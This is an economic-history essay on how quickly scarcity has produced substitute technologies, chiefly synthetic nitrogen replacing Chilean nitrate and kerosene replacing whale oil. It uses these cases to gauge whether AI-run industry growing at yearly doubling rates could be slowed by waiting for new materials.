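# How Long Scarcity Has Taken to Produce New Technology, and What That Implies for AI-Directed Industrial Growth

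## What does it mean for scarcity to force an invention, and how is its speed measured?

When a raw material runs short, people usually find more of it, use less of it, or switch to a substitute. Occasionally no substitute exists, and someone has to invent one. Economists call it induced innovation when a change in the relative cost of inputs steers invention, usually towards saving or replacing the input that has become more expensive. Familiar examples are synthetic fertilizer, kerosene for lamps and synthetic rubber. In the popular account of each, the shortage came first and scientists then found a solution.

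How long scarcity has taken to produce inventions matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Damon Binder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving estimates that physical output could double roughly every year once AI can do the work that people do. Binder does not regard scarce raw materials as a hard barrier. Even so, if AI-run industry needed twice as much of every metal each year, it might have to wait for substitutes, and history may give some idea of how long.

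In *Innovative responses to materials shortages* (1976), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that market economies have many ways of adapting to scarcity, and that technological change is the most powerful of them in the long run. He was broadly hopeful, but acknowledged that past successes cannot rule out that the world has reached a turning point. The length of that long run matters more the faster an economy grows. If an economy doubles every year and its use of a material grows in step, that use grows sixteenfold during a four-year wait for new technology. Over a forty-year wait it would have to grow about a trillionfold, so the expansion would stall long before the technology arrived.

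### Hicks's idea

The British economist John Hicks set out the theory in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He wanted to know why so many inventions save labour and so few save capital, and could think of only one clear capital-saving case, wireless. He proposed that a change in relative prices "is itself a spur to invention", specifically to invention that economises on whatever has become relatively expensive. Capital in Europe had grown faster than labour for centuries, so labour became relatively more expensive and inventors kept looking for ways to use less of it. Hicks called inventions prompted by changes in relative prices "induced" and all others "autonomous". He had no measurements to test the theory, and claimed only that the known facts did not contradict it.

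Suppose a pizzeria owner spends $200 a day on wages and $150 on cheese, and a month of tinkering could cut either bill by a tenth. Finding a way to use less labor would save $20 a day and finding a way to use less cheese would save $15, so the owner works on saving labor. If the price of cheese then doubles, using less cheese would save $30 a day while using less labor would still save $20, so the owner switches to saving cheese.

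Suppose the result is a machine that spreads cheese with less waste. If it costs $20 a day to run, it would have lost money at the old cheese price, and it will fall out of use if cheese becomes cheap again. If it costs $10 a day, it would have been profitable even at the old price, and the price rise only prompted someone to look for it. Hicks also drew this distinction, and thought inventions of the second kind were real but perhaps not very common. The distinction matters for the history because an invention that would always have been profitable might have arrived without any shortage.

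Other economists doubted the whole mechanism. Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, quotes W. E. G. Salter's objection that a business wants to lower its total costs, so when labour is expensive it welcomes any saving, including a saving of capital. Ruttan and Hayami, in *Strategies for Agricultural Development*, answer with an argument by Syed Ahmad. A firm has a limited research budget and several possible innovations to spend it on, and after a price rise, the one that cuts total cost the most will tend to be the one that saves the input that became more expensive. The pizzeria owner reasoned the same way. The reply seems right, but it assumes that the rival projects are about equally feasible. If the cheese problem is hard to solve and the kitchen problem is easy, the owner will keep working on the kitchen however much cheese costs.

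Ruttan and Hayami's evidence comes from farming. Japan and Taiwan, which were short of land, developed crop varieties that turn fertilizer into higher yields per hectare, while the United States, Canada and Australia, which were short of labour, developed machinery. This contrast fits well with Hicks's argument, which later economists formalised as the theory of directed technical change, but neither the contrast nor the argument indicates how quickly inventors respond to scarcity.

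### What ran short, and what people did about it

Scarcity can mean at least four things, and they put different kinds of pressure on buyers.

- **Depletion.** The best deposits go first and costs creep up over decades. Tilton (1984), in *Material Substitution*, gives the example of American timber, which seemed endless for much of the nineteenth century and had many people worried by its end.
- **Demand outgrowing supply.** Nothing has run out, but buyers want more than the existing mines, plantations or workers can deliver. On the eve of the Crimean War in 1854 the British government wanted more firearms than a small body of skilled gunmakers would produce on acceptable terms, and supplies almost broke down.
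- **Monopoly pricing.** One seller controls enough of the supply to set the price. Japan tried this with natural camphor after occupying Formosa, now Taiwan, in 1895.
- **Embargo**, which here includes blockade and war. The Napoleonic Wars cut France off from Spanish barilla, a plant ash that was a source of alkali.

An AI-directed expansion, in which AI systems and robots do industrial work and build more robots and factories, would probably run into the second of these before the others, because the ore would be in the ground but the mines to extract it would not yet exist.

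These differences affect how fast people react. Depletion is visible long in advance, but the signal in any one year is weak. An embargo may come without warning, but as Rosenberg observes, it removes a doubt that holds back most inventors, which is whether anyone will buy the product. Customers were already buying the original just before the embargo. But a blockade can end or a monopolist can cut the price, and either may ruin someone who has just built a factory for the substitute. Tilton, who studied tin in drinks cans, solder and plastic pipe, found that manufacturers put off re-equipping until they were reasonably sure that a change in prices would last.

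People can respond to scarcity in four ways. The pizzeria owner can find another dairy (new supply), waste less cheese (thrift), or buy a cheaper kind that the wholesaler already stocks (a known substitute). Or a food chemist can develop a milk-free product that melts like mozzarella. Only the chemist's product is a forced invention, but popular accounts tend to credit invention for all four responses.

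Much of the relief from the American timber shortage came from substitutes that were already known. Tilton credits coal, petroleum and natural gas as fuels, and iron, steel, aluminium, cement and plastics as materials. People had burned coal and built with iron and cement long before the American forests thinned. Britain also used existing technology to end its gun crisis. A government commission went to the United States and bought large quantities of American gunmaking machinery for the arsenal at Enfield. Rosenberg dates the arrival of American mass-production methods in Europe from that purchase.

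The line between thrift and invention is harder to draw. According to Tilton, new technology cut the tin in an average tinplate drinks container by 93 percent between 1950 and 1977. This was thrift, because tin still coated the can, but it took inventors to achieve, and Hicks would readily have called it induced. A history that counts only replacements will therefore miss some of the inventions that scarcity produced.

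The responses need to be sorted because their speeds differ so much that averaging known substitutes with inventions would make invention seem faster than it is. Tilton describes a canmaking line, introduced in about 1976, that could switch between aluminium and tinplate in four hours, but such flexibility was rare. Switching to a known substitute that needed different equipment took at least as long as building the equipment, and usually longer. Substitutions that needed new technology took longest, and Tilton found both the delay and the size of the effect hard to predict.

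### Five dates

In a hypothetical country, all furniture makers use a glue boiled from the resin of trees on one island. The trees dwindle, and eventually a chemist makes a synthetic glue that takes over the market. Five dates describe this episode.

| Date | What marks it | The imaginary glue |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Someone in a position to know says publicly that supply will fall short, or the supply stops | 1900 |
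| Start of serious research | A paid team begins work on a replacement | 1926 |
| Laboratory proof | The replacement works on a small scale | 1932 |
| First commercial plant | A factory sells it to ordinary customers | 1936 |
| Crossover | The replacement first supplies more of the market than the material it replaces | 1940 |

A lag is the time between two of these dates, and its length means little unless we know which two. The glue took four years to go from laboratory proof to first commercial plant, but forty to go from warning to crossover. For twenty-six of those forty years nobody did any research, presumably because resin was still cheap enough. Research and engineering together took ten years, and the factories took another four to win more than half the market.

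Real technologies show the same spread. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, timed the early life of sixteen technologies, from the steam engine to the compact fluorescent lamp. Their preferred measure runs from the first sustained commercial production to adoption by 2.5 percent of potential users, and it gives an average of 22 years. The average rises to 75 years with the earliest defensible start and the latest defensible end. Wind power took either 15 or 115 years, because its first applications date from the 1890s and sustained commercial production in Denmark began almost a century later. Fluid catalytic cracking, an oil-refining process, took 4 or 5 years, depending on the start and end points chosen.

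Even the longer average may understate how long new technology takes to emerge in response to scarcity. Bento and Wilson chose technologies that had reached a mass market, which leaves out the failures, and their preferred end point falls well short of a crossover. They also found that technologies that fitted into existing networks and habits got through the early phase faster. That is plausible, and it would favour a synthetic material that works in the old machines, but it rests on sixteen cases that they sorted by their own judgement.

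The five dates do not always fall in order. If the laboratory proof came before the warning, the replacement may already have been a known substitute when it was needed. A plant can also run for years while the old material keeps most of the market, and crossover may never happen.

### Evidence that scarcity was the cause

An invention that follows a shortage may have had nothing to do with it. Rosenberg collected dozens of suggestive episodes but conceded that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing". He also noted that businesses always want to cut costs, so that desire cannot explain why an invention came in one decade and not another. Something more specific must have drawn attention to the problem.

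If scarcity caused the research, the research should have started, or at least grown sharply, after a warning of shortage or a rise in price. A discovery made before the shortage needs another explanation, although the shortage may still explain why somebody built a factory to use it. By this standard, some well-known claims are weaker than they seem. Rosenberg, for example, calls Japan's camphor monopoly a powerful stimulus to the search for a synthetic process, but does not say when the search began or succeeded.

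What inventors and their funders said is often more informative. The engineer William Fairbairn wrote that a strike of boiler-makers had stopped part of his works in Manchester, and that he had resolved to do the job by machinery instead. He patented a riveting machine in 1837. Fairbairn named a shortage of labour, and his machine did the work that had stopped. Henry Bessemer's steelmaking process also dates from a crisis, the Crimean War. By his own account, he had designed a gun too powerful for cast iron to withstand. He tested it in France in late December 1854 and applied for a patent on better metal on January 10, 1855. The war prompted the work, but his complaint was that cast iron was weak, not that it was scarce.

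Such testimony can be unreliable, because memoirs are written decades after the event and an inventor looking for money has good reason to exaggerate a shortage. Letters, budgets and minutes from the time are better evidence where they survive.

A rising price on the metal exchange is weak evidence that scarcity forced an invention unless the metal was a significant part of the inventor's own costs. Tilton found that tin made up 18 to 35 percent of the cost of the tin-based stabilizers used in plastic pipe, but 1 percent or less of the price of the pipe. The stabilizer makers worked hard to use less tin and cut the tin content by almost half. Builders had little reason to consider tin when choosing pipe, and tin consumption in pipe rose as they switched from copper and iron to plastic.

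A flat price does not rule out scarcity as the cause, since governments can hold prices down in wartime and people can fund research because they fear a future shortage. In those cases the evidence has to come from the funders' stated reasons. It also helps to ask, as Hicks did about the cheese machine, whether the invention would have been profitable at the old price. If so, scarcity may have made it come sooner, but it is hard to say that scarcity was necessary.

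## How long did it take to replace guano and Chilean nitrate?

Most crops cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. They need fixed nitrogen, which is nitrogen in a compound such as ammonia or a nitrate. Bacteria in the soil and on the roots of clover, peas and beans fix some, but heavily cropped fields usually lose nitrogen faster than they regain it. Makers of explosives need the same compounds. In the nineteenth century the largest supplies were mined, first in Peru and then in Chile.

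On September 7, 1898, the British chemist William Crookes warned that Chile's nitrate deposits would not last, in an address he later reprinted in *The Wheat Problem* (1917). Fifteen years later, on September 9, 1913, the German chemical company BASF started the first factory to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air. That interval is a poor measure of how long a forced invention takes, because nitrate was not running out in those years, its price had hardly changed since the 1880s, and research on one of the processes that replaced it had begun three years before Crookes spoke.

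### From guano to nitrate

Guano, or accumulated seabird droppings, was the first nitrogen fertilizer traded on a large scale. *Nitrate* (Bastias Saavedra, 2014) reports that Peru exported more than 10 million tons between 1840 and 1870, and that the deposits soon ran down. Farmers turned to sodium nitrate, or Chile saltpetre, which miners extracted from caliche, an ore in the Atacama desert.

Nitrate was already a known substitute when guano ran short, so nobody had to invent one. *Production and Agricultural Use of Sodium Nitrate* (Merz and Fletcher, 1937) puts the first exports to Europe in 1830, a decade before the guano boom. The trade grew slowly until about 1880 and quickly after that. Chile took the main nitrate provinces from Peru and Bolivia in the war of 1879 to 1883. By the 1890s, Bastias Saavedra estimates, Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen the world used.

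Most of the rest was ammonia, a by-product of heating coal in gasworks and coke ovens. In *Nitrogen*, the Harvard chemist Grinnell Jones (1920) explained that this source could not have filled a gap because coke ovens ran when people wanted coke. The price of ammonia made little difference, Jones observed, except where it led owners to replace old ovens that let the ammonia escape.

### Was nitrate running out?

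Local authorities whom Crookes considered cautious estimated that the caliche would last another twenty to thirty years at exports of a little over a million tons a year. He raised the estimate to fifty years by including poorer ore that nobody could yet refine at a profit. But he thought that growing enough wheat would require far more nitrate. He expected bread-eaters to need 3,260 million bushels by about 1930, up from 2,070 million in 1898. He saw too little spare land to grow the extra wheat, so the average yield would have to rise from 12.7 bushels an acre to 20. Field trials at Rothamsted, an English research station, indicated that each extra bushel took about 23 pounds of nitrate. Raising the yield that much on 163 million acres would take 12 million tons a year, and at that rate even the fifty-year supply would last only about four years.

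Other estimates of how long Chilean nitrate would last ranged from about 20 years to 300. The historian of chemistry Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*, gives a range of two decades to half a century, with estimates of more than a century from within the nitrate industry. *The Elements of Economic Geology* put the reserves at 70 to 200 million tons, enough for at least 35 to 40 years. A newspaper report headed *Nitrate Supplies* gave a figure of 300 years. In 1913 Chile's inspector of nitrate deposits told his government that it had nothing to fear for 200 years.

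Some of these people had a stake in the answer. Chile's government drew about half its revenue from the export duty on nitrate. On the other side, the German chemist Otto Witt predicted in 1905 that supplies would begin to run out by the mid-1920s. Travis notes that Witt had worked as a consultant to two inventors of a rival process.

The optimists proved closer to the truth. The estimate Crookes took from his cautious authorities implied that the good ore would run out between 1918 and 1928, or sooner at the faster rate at which Chile went on to mine it. But production reached 3.3 million short tons (a short ton is 907 kilograms) in 1917, more than in the last year before the war. A new refining process in 1927 allowed some plants to work much poorer ore, and Chile was still exporting nitrate when Merz and Fletcher wrote in 1937. The expected surge in demand from wheat growers had not come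 either. In 1917 Crookes reported that the world's average yield was still only 13 bushels an acre, and he conceded that his critics had been right on some points.

Prices gave little sign of scarcity. Merz and Fletcher list American wholesale prices, unadjusted for inflation, for 20 pounds of nitrogen as nitrate: $2.75 in 1885, $2.36 in 1895, $2.97 in 1905 and $2.76 in 1910. The rise of about 26% between 1895 and 1905 may have encouraged some inventors, but by 1910 the price was only one cent above its 1885 level. Chile's nitrate exports more than doubled between Crookes's address and 1913.

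Monopoly probably mattered more than the price trend suggests. Chilean producers controlled the price, and the export duty of $11.19 a short ton came to about 72 cents on 20 pounds of nitrogen, or a quarter of what an American buyer paid in 1910. That left room for a competitor to undercut Chile. But the duty also made investment riskier because, as Jones pointed out, Chile could reduce or abolish it if a competitor began to threaten the industry.

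Germany had a further reason to worry, because it bought more Chilean nitrate than any other country and the British navy could stop the ships. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald explained this danger in a newspaper in 1903, writing that "without saltpetre the best military is almost helpless". He had already tried to make ammonia himself.

BASF had a simpler motive. It made dyes and was looking for other products around 1900, and Travis describes nitrogen fixation as the hardest of the problems open to it and very profitable if solved. He also says that fear of depletion and of the Chilean monopoly drew European inventors to the subject. That seems right for the field as a whole, but the inventors were responding to a disputed forecast of scarcity, when buyers could still get all the nitrate they wanted at about the old price.

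### Electric arcs

One way to fix nitrogen is to imitate lightning. When air passes through a hot enough electric arc, a little of its nitrogen and oxygen combine to form nitric oxide. The nitric oxide has to cool at once or it breaks up again. Once cooled, it takes up more oxygen and dissolves in water to make nitric acid, which reacts with limestone to give calcium nitrate, a fertilizer.

By a strict reading of the five dates, the laboratory proof of this chemistry came before the warning, because Crookes had shown a flame of burning nitrogen to the Royal Society in 1892. Inventors still lacked a furnace that worked on a large scale and electricity cheap enough to run it. Crookes calculated from small experiments by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that a ton of nitrate would cost £26 with electricity from steam engines but no more than £5 with electricity from Niagara Falls, compared with £7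 10s for a ton from Chile. A commercial attempt at Niagara in 1901 failed because the furnace was poorly designed.

The solution came from Norway, where the physicist Kristian Birkeland, who had been developing an electromagnetic cannon, met the engineer Samuel Eyde in 1903. Eyde wanted the most powerful artificial lightning anyone could make. Birkeland used a magnetic field to spread an arc into a disc of flame two metres across, with air blowing through it. According to Travis, a small factory with three furnaces started work in Notodden in May 1905, and full-scale commercial production followed in October 1907.

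The drawback of the process was its use of electricity, which Jones gives as 8.4 kilowatt-years, or about 74,000 kilowatt-hours, for each metric ton of fixed nitrogen. Only 3 or 4 percent of that went into combining nitrogen with oxygen, and most of the rest heated air that passed through unchanged. Norwegian waterfalls supplied power for $10 a kilowatt-year or less, so the electricity for a ton of nitrogen cost at most $84, while a ton of nitrogen in nitrate sold for about $300 in the United States. At Niagara the same electricity would have cost about three times as much. The owners of a plant in North Carolina abandoned it because they could earn more by selling the power. The process was therefore profitable in only a few places, and in 1913 it supplied about 2 percent of the world's fixed nitrogen.

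### Cyanamide

Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro, two German chemists, were looking for a new way to make sodium cyanide for the company Dynamit AG. Mining companies used the compound to extract gold from ore. In 1895 Frank and Caro found that hot barium carbide and hot calcium carbide both absorb nitrogen. Three years later their colleague Fritz Rothe identified the product from calcium carbide as calcium cyanamide. Frank's son and a colleague did not suggest it as a fertilizer until 1901, after Caro had found that it releases ammonia in damp soil.

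The manufacturer heats lime and coke in an electric furnace to make calcium carbide, grinds the carbide to powder, and heats it in pure nitrogen to 1,000°C or more:

CaC₂ + N₂ → CaCN₂ + C

Once started, the reaction produces enough heat to sustain itself. The process needed about 17,000 to 20,000 kilowatt-hours (2.0 to 2.3 kilowatt-years) per metric ton of nitrogen, roughly a quarter of what the arc process needed, although it also consumed coke. Farmers could spread cyanamide directly, but it irritated the skin and reacted badly with phosphate fertilizer. Steam could convert it into ammonia.

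Building a factory that lasted took longer than working out the chemistry. The first factory, at Piano d'Orta in Italy, opened in about 1905 and failed because its externally heated vessels wore out too quickly. It restarted in 1907 with ovens that heated the carbide from within, and it then made 4,000 tons of cyanamide a year. A rival process, which used calcium chloride as a catalyst to lower the temperature to 700 or 800°C, proved uneconomic at its first German plant in 1904 but went into production near Cologne in October 1907.

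### Ammonia from its elements

The most direct route is to combine nitrogen with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

Nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form ammonia, and ammonia breaks back down into nitrogen and hydrogen, until the two reactions balance. Four volumes of nitrogen and hydrogen make two of ammonia, so high pressure shifts the balance towards ammonia. Forming ammonia also gives off heat, so high temperature shifts the balance back. The yield would be good at low temperature, but the gases react so slowly that almost no ammonia forms. Only a catalyst, which speeds up the reaction without moving the balance, can give a useful speed at a moderate temperature.

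In experiments that he began in 1904 for a Viennese chemical company, Fritz Haber of the technical university in Karlsruhe got only 0.005 percent ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at 1,000°C and ordinary pressure. At equilibrium, ammonia's share of the gas is proportional to the total pressure as long as that share is small, so 200 atmospheres would raise it to about 1 percent at the same temperature. Haber calculated that cooling the gas to 600°C at that pressure would raise the share to about 8 percent, enough for a factory to condense out the ammonia and recirculate the remaining gas.

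Others had tried before Fritz Haber. In March 1900 Ostwald told BASF that he could make ammonia by passing hydrogen and nitrogen over hot iron wire. BASF asked Carl Bosch, a 25-year-old chemist who had joined the company the year before, to test the claim. Bosch found that the ammonia was not forming directly from the two gases, and it may have come from iron nitride instead. In France, Henri Le Châtelier understood that the process needed a compromise between pressure, temperature and catalyst, and he patented a version in 1901. He stopped after his apparatus blew up. Ostwald had the right metal and Le Châtelier the right principle eight or nine years before anyone made the process work.

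BASF spent much of that time on other methods. Bosch worked on metal cyanides and nitrides from 1902, and the company built a pilot plant for barium cyanide in 1907 but abandoned it the next year. It also developed its own arc furnace and joined the Norwegians in a venture to use it, then withdrew in 1911. When BASF first approached Haber, in March 1908, it wanted his expertise on arcs as well as on ammonia. At the end of May 1909, its head of research was still promoting the company's arc furnace at a congress in London.

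Meanwhile, the physical chemist Walther Nernst, who had used pressure in his own experiments, had claimed that Haber's figure of 0.005 percent was too high. Partly out of annoyance, Haber repeated the work at high pressure to defend his figure. His assistant Robert Le Rossignol built a steel apparatus less than a metre high, with a valve of his own design that could control hot gas at 200 atmospheres. They tried one metal after another as a catalyst and found that osmium worked best.

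On July 1, 1909, Bosch came to Karlsruhe with two colleagues to see Haber's ammonia apparatus run. A bolt on one of the seals gave way under the pressure, and Bosch went home. The other two stayed, and the next day liquid ammonia began to appear.

### From the bench to Oppau

BASF put Bosch in charge of scaling the apparatus up to a factory. His Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932), lists three problems his team worked on at the same time: producing hydrogen and nitrogen cheaply, finding a practical catalyst, and building a durable reactor.

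Osmium was far scarcer than the nitrate it would have helped replace, so BASF needed another catalyst. The company had bought up the world's supply of osmium, which Bosch put at a few kilograms. Alwin Mittasch led the search for a replacement. A colleague designed a small test reactor that took about two grams of catalyst, and BASF built 24 copies and ran them day and night. After more than 2,000 tests, Mittasch's group settled on iron with small amounts of other substances that made it more active. Ostwald had been right to choose iron, but pure iron was not good enough. The number of tests eventually grew to 20,000.

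The reactor was harder. Bosch's first production tubes had steel walls about three centimetres thick, and he put them in a reinforced concrete chamber away from everyone else. Both burst after 80 hours. He suspected that nitrogen had made the steel brittle, but chemical analysis found none in the damaged metal. Bosch had trained as a metallurgist, and he examined the steel under a microscope, which chemical engineers of the time rarely did. Hot hydrogen under pressure had seeped into the wall and removed the carbon that gives ordinary steel its strength. Some of the carbon had turned into methane, which was trapped inside the metal and cracked it. The team tried other metals, but hydrogen either destroyed them or passed through them.

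Bosch concluded that he could not keep hydrogen out of steel and would have to make it harmless. He built the reactor wall in two layers. A thin inner tube of soft iron, which had little carbon for the hydrogen to remove, held in the gas, and a thick jacket of ordinary steel around it withstood the pressure. Hydrogen that seeped through the tube ran along shallow grooves and out through small holes in the jacket before it could build up pressure and attack the steel. The inner tube still turned brittle in time, but the jacket held it in place and left it no room to expand.

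A four-metre reactor built on this principle passed its tests on March 5, 1911, twenty months after the demonstration in Karlsruhe. Building the full plant at Oppau, near BASF's main works, took another thirty months. The plant needed reactors eight metres high, compressors of a kind no industry had used, and hydrogen made from steam and hot coke. Production began on September 9, 1913, at 20 tons of ammonia a day and soon reached 30.

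The electricity requirement had fallen to about 0.4 kilowatt-years per ton of nitrogen, or 3,500 kilowatt-hours, one-twentieth of what the arc process used. That figure understates the total energy used because it excludes the coke used to make hydrogen, but the lower electricity requirement meant that a plant no longer had to be next to a waterfall.

According to Jones, the Oppau plant was a commercial success before the war, and BASF was already seeking long-term contracts abroad. Nitrate was no more expensive than usual at the time. In Hicks's terms, ammonia synthesis would probably have been profitable at the old price, so scarcity may have hastened its invention but was probably not necessary for it.

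### The blockade

Germany consumed about 222,500 tons of fixed nitrogen in 1913, according to a newspaper account that Travis cites. Chilean nitrate supplied 52 percent and by-product ammonia from coal 41 percent. The arc, cyanamide and ammonia-synthesis processes together supplied less than 7 percent.

War cut off the largest of these sources. According to Bastias Saavedra, Germany took 38 percent of Chilean exports in 1912, 23 percent in 1914, and none from 1915 to the end of the war. In the first months of the war, a German squadron had instead stopped shipments to the Allies, until the British navy sank it off the Falkland Islands in December 1914.

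Germany had some nitrate in stock and captured more in Antwerp. Travis puts the captured amount at more than 20,000 tons, which would have replaced less than two weeks of peacetime imports. Jones puts it at 400,000 tons, enough for about six months.

Explosives require nitric acid, so the army needed a way to make it from ammonia. In 1900 and 1901, Ostwald and his assistant Eberhard Brauer had developed a process that passed ammonia and air over hot platinum. A plant in the Ruhr had used it since 1908 with ammonia from coke ovens. In peacetime this acid could not compete with acid made from Chilean nitrate, so only the war made large-scale production worthwhile. Platinum came from Russia and was now scarce too, but in July 1914, just before the war began, BASF had found an iron-based catalyst that could replace it. In October Bosch assured the army that an enlarged Oppau plant could supply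 what it needed. The government agreed to a six-million-mark subsidy in January 1915, and BASF was making concentrated nitric acid by May.

The table gives German production of fixed nitrogen by the two main synthetic processes, from figures Jones collected. The cyanamide figures use his conversion rate of 18 percent nitrogen.

| Year | Ammonia synthesis (short tons of nitrogen) | Cyanamide (short tons of nitrogen) |
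|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 7,000 | 4,800 |
| 1914 | 14,000 | 7,100 (capacity) |
| 1915 | 34,000 | 99,000 (capacity) |
| 1916 | 68,000 | 99,000 (capacity) |
| 1917 | 113,000 | 79,000 |
| 1918 | 215,000 | 60,000 |

Some of these numbers are annual rates, not actual output. Oppau ran for less than four months of 1913, too short a time to make 7,000 tons. The 1918 figure matches almost exactly the 650 tons of ammonia a day that Travis reports for the end of the war. For cyanamide in 1918, Travis gives a rate of about 600,000 tons of product a year, almost double Jones's figure.

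Cyanamide probably did at least as much as ammonia synthesis to keep Germany supplied with nitrogen in the first half of the war, because German manufacturers already knew how to make it and the government paid for a rapid expansion from March 1915. Popular accounts usually give ammonia synthesis the credit. In 1918 the dye company Hoechst, which relied heavily on cyanamide, was making 375 tons of nitric acid a day, compared with BASF's 140. Output of by-product ammonia from coal rose only slightly, from 121,000 short tons of nitrogen in 1913 to at most 134,000 by the end of the war. On these figures, the two synthetic processes had made up for the lost Chilean nitrogen by 1917 at the latest, and possibly in 1916.

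Output from ammonia synthesis rose about thirtyfold between 1913 and 1918, a doubling time of roughly one year, the pace Binder expects for physical output as a whole. Much of the later growth came from a second plant at Leuna, in central Germany. BASF began building there on May 19, 1916 and sent out the first tank wagons of ammonia on April 27, 1917, just over eleven months later. By the end of the war, Leuna was producing 400 tons a day and Oppau 250.

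Money and urgency alone do not explain that speed, because the United States had both. Congress voted $20 million for nitrogen fixation in June 1916. Work on an ammonia plant in Alabama began in October 1917, using designs that an American company had tested only on a small scale. At the armistice thirteen months later, the plant was partly in operation, but design mistakes kept it from running properly. A much larger cyanamide plant nearby was also unfinished, but it worked, because its engineers came from a company that had been running a similar plant at Niagara for years. Britain had barely laid the foundations of its own ammonia plant by the armistice, and *The Nitrogen Industry* complained in 1922 that it was the only great power still without a synthetic nitrogen industry. Jones attributed Germany's success to having working plants that its engineers already understood in every detail.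 BASF had acquired that knowledge between 1909 and 1913, before the blockade.

### When synthetic nitrogen overtook Chile

In Germany, replacements overtook Chilean nitrate in 1915, or soon after if captured stocks are counted, because nitrate shipments stopped arriving. Worldwide, Chilean nitrate was still ahead when the war ended, as it had been in 1913.

| Source | Share of world fixed nitrogen, 1913 |
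|---|---|
| Chilean nitrate | 51% |
| By-product ammonia | 38% |
| Cyanamide | 8% |
| Electric arc | 2% |
| Ammonia synthesis | 1% |

In 1918 Chile produced about 496,000 short tons of nitrogen. Synthetic processes made roughly 400,000, or four-fifths as much. This total combines Jones's figures for ammonia synthesis and cyanamide with an allowance of about 30,000 tons for the arc process.

Worldwide, production of nitrogen fixed from the air probably overtook Chilean nitrate in the first half of the 1920s. Jones expected German synthetic plants to have a capacity of about 419,000 short tons once complete, and cyanamide plants elsewhere had made nearly 100,000 in 1918. Together with arc-process plants, that comes to more than Chile had produced even in 1917. But the German figure is for capacity rather than output, and many wartime plants closed, including the American ones, so the date could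 be off by a few years.

Prices also suggest that the replacement happened in the same decade. By 1925, nitrogen in cyanamide cost a third less than nitrogen in Chilean nitrate, according to Merz and Fletcher's figures. The price of 20 pounds of nitrogen in nitrate fell from $4.44 in 1920 to $1.47 in 1935, partly because of the Depression. American imports of sodium nitrate dropped from 1.16 million short tons in 1928 to about 440,000 in 1935, by which time the United States was exporting a synthetic version.

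The five dates, for each of the three processes, are these:

| | Electric arc | Cyanamide | Ammonia synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1898 | 1898 | 1898 |
| Start of serious research | 1903 | 1895 | 1900 |
| Laboratory proof | 1903 | 1898 | 1909 |
| First commercial plant | 1905 | 1907 | 1913 |
| *Lag, research to proof* | under 1 year | 3 years | 9 years |
| *Lag, proof to plant* | 2 years | 9 years | 4 years |
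| *Lag, warning to plant* | 7 years | 9 years | 15 years |

In Germany, the crossover shared by the processes came about 17 years after the warning and about two years after Oppau opened. Worldwide, it came 22 to 27 years after the warning and seven to twelve years after Oppau opened.

Several of the entries depend on judgement. Dating the arc process's laboratory proof to Crookes's flame of 1892 would lengthen the lag between proof and plant to thirteen years. Counting cyanamide from 1901, when it was first proposed as a fertilizer, would shorten its lag to six years. Dating ammonia research from Haber's first experiments in 1904 would cut it from nine years to five, but would leave out two failures that were part of the search.

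During the longest delay, from the warning to Oppau, Chile more than doubled its nitrate exports, so farmers did not have to wait for Haber and Bosch to finish. BASF dropped barium cyanide and withdrew from the arc process, and its first reactors burst, but none of this left anyone short of nitrogen.

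## Did scarce whales bring kerosene, and scarce wood bring coke?

People often cite two older inventions as examples of scarcity forcing new technology. In one story, whalers killed so many whales that whale oil became unaffordable, and kerosene replaced it in lamps. In the other, English ironmasters burned so much wood that they had to learn to smelt iron with coke, which is coal baked without air.

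Prices partly support both claims. Whale oil became much more expensive before kerosene came on the market, and charcoal became more expensive before Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke in 1709. But sperm whales were probably still plentiful when kerosene appeared, and ironmasters kept building charcoal furnaces for about forty years after Darby's success.

### Why whale oil became expensive

American whalers sold two kinds of oil. Sperm oil, from sperm whales, burned brightly and had little smell. The cheaper kind, called whale oil, came from right whales, bowheads and other baleen whales, and smelled bad. *Product Markets* (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, 1997), a chapter of a history of American whaling, gives yearly catches for the American fleet and prices at New Bedford, its main port. The table averages these figures over five-year periods, with prices in 1880 dollars.

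| Years | Sperm oil catch (million gallons a year) | Sperm oil price per gallon | Whale oil catch (million gallons a year) | Whale oil price per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–35 | 3.7 | $0.84 | 4.5 | $0.31 |
| 1836–40 | 4.6 | $0.85 | 6.3 | $0.32 |
| 1841–45 | 5.0 | $1.00 | 7.0 | $0.42 |
| 1846–50 | 3.3 | $1.23 | 7.9 | $0.46 |
| 1851–55 | 2.7 | $1.44 | 7.4 | $0.62 |
| 1856–60 | 2.6 | $1.39 | 5.9 | $0.61 |
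| 1861–65 | 1.8 | $1.24 | 2.8 | $0.65 |
| 1866–70 | 1.5 | $1.25 | 2.4 | $0.57 |
| 1871–75 | 1.3 | $1.17 | 1.4 | $0.49 |
| 1876–80 | 1.3 | $1.06 | 1.0 | $0.49 |

Between the late 1830s and the early 1850s, the price of sperm oil rose by 71 percent while the catch fell by 41 percent. This means sperm oil had become more expensive to supply, since a loss of customers alone would have lowered the price too.

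Overhunting does not seem to have made sperm whales scarce. *Whale blubber and horse manure* argues that the many whalers at sea could find few whales because they had already killed so many. Davis and colleagues, in *Natural Resources* (1997), checked this idea for sperm whales. They divided the oil that ships landed by the average yield of a whale, added a tenth for animals that escaped and died of their wounds, and scaled the result up to include other countries' fleets. Depending on the yield assumed, they estimated that whalers killed between 184,000 and 331,000 sperm whales from 1805 to 1900, or 8 to 18 percent of an original population of 1.8 to 2.4 million. If heavy hunting had left mostly young animals, the average yield per whale should also have fallen, but it did not.

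The population estimates are rough, and whales may have become warier without becoming much scarcer. The New Bedford fleet's productivity did fall by more than half between 1850 and the end of the Civil War in 1865. But *In Retrospect* (1997), by Davis and colleagues, summarises their statistical analysis, in which hunting pressure had no large effect on productivity and wages on shore had a strong one. Growing American industries hired away many of the best crewmen. Davis and colleagues allow that whalers may have overhunted some baleen whales, such as right whales in the North Pacific.

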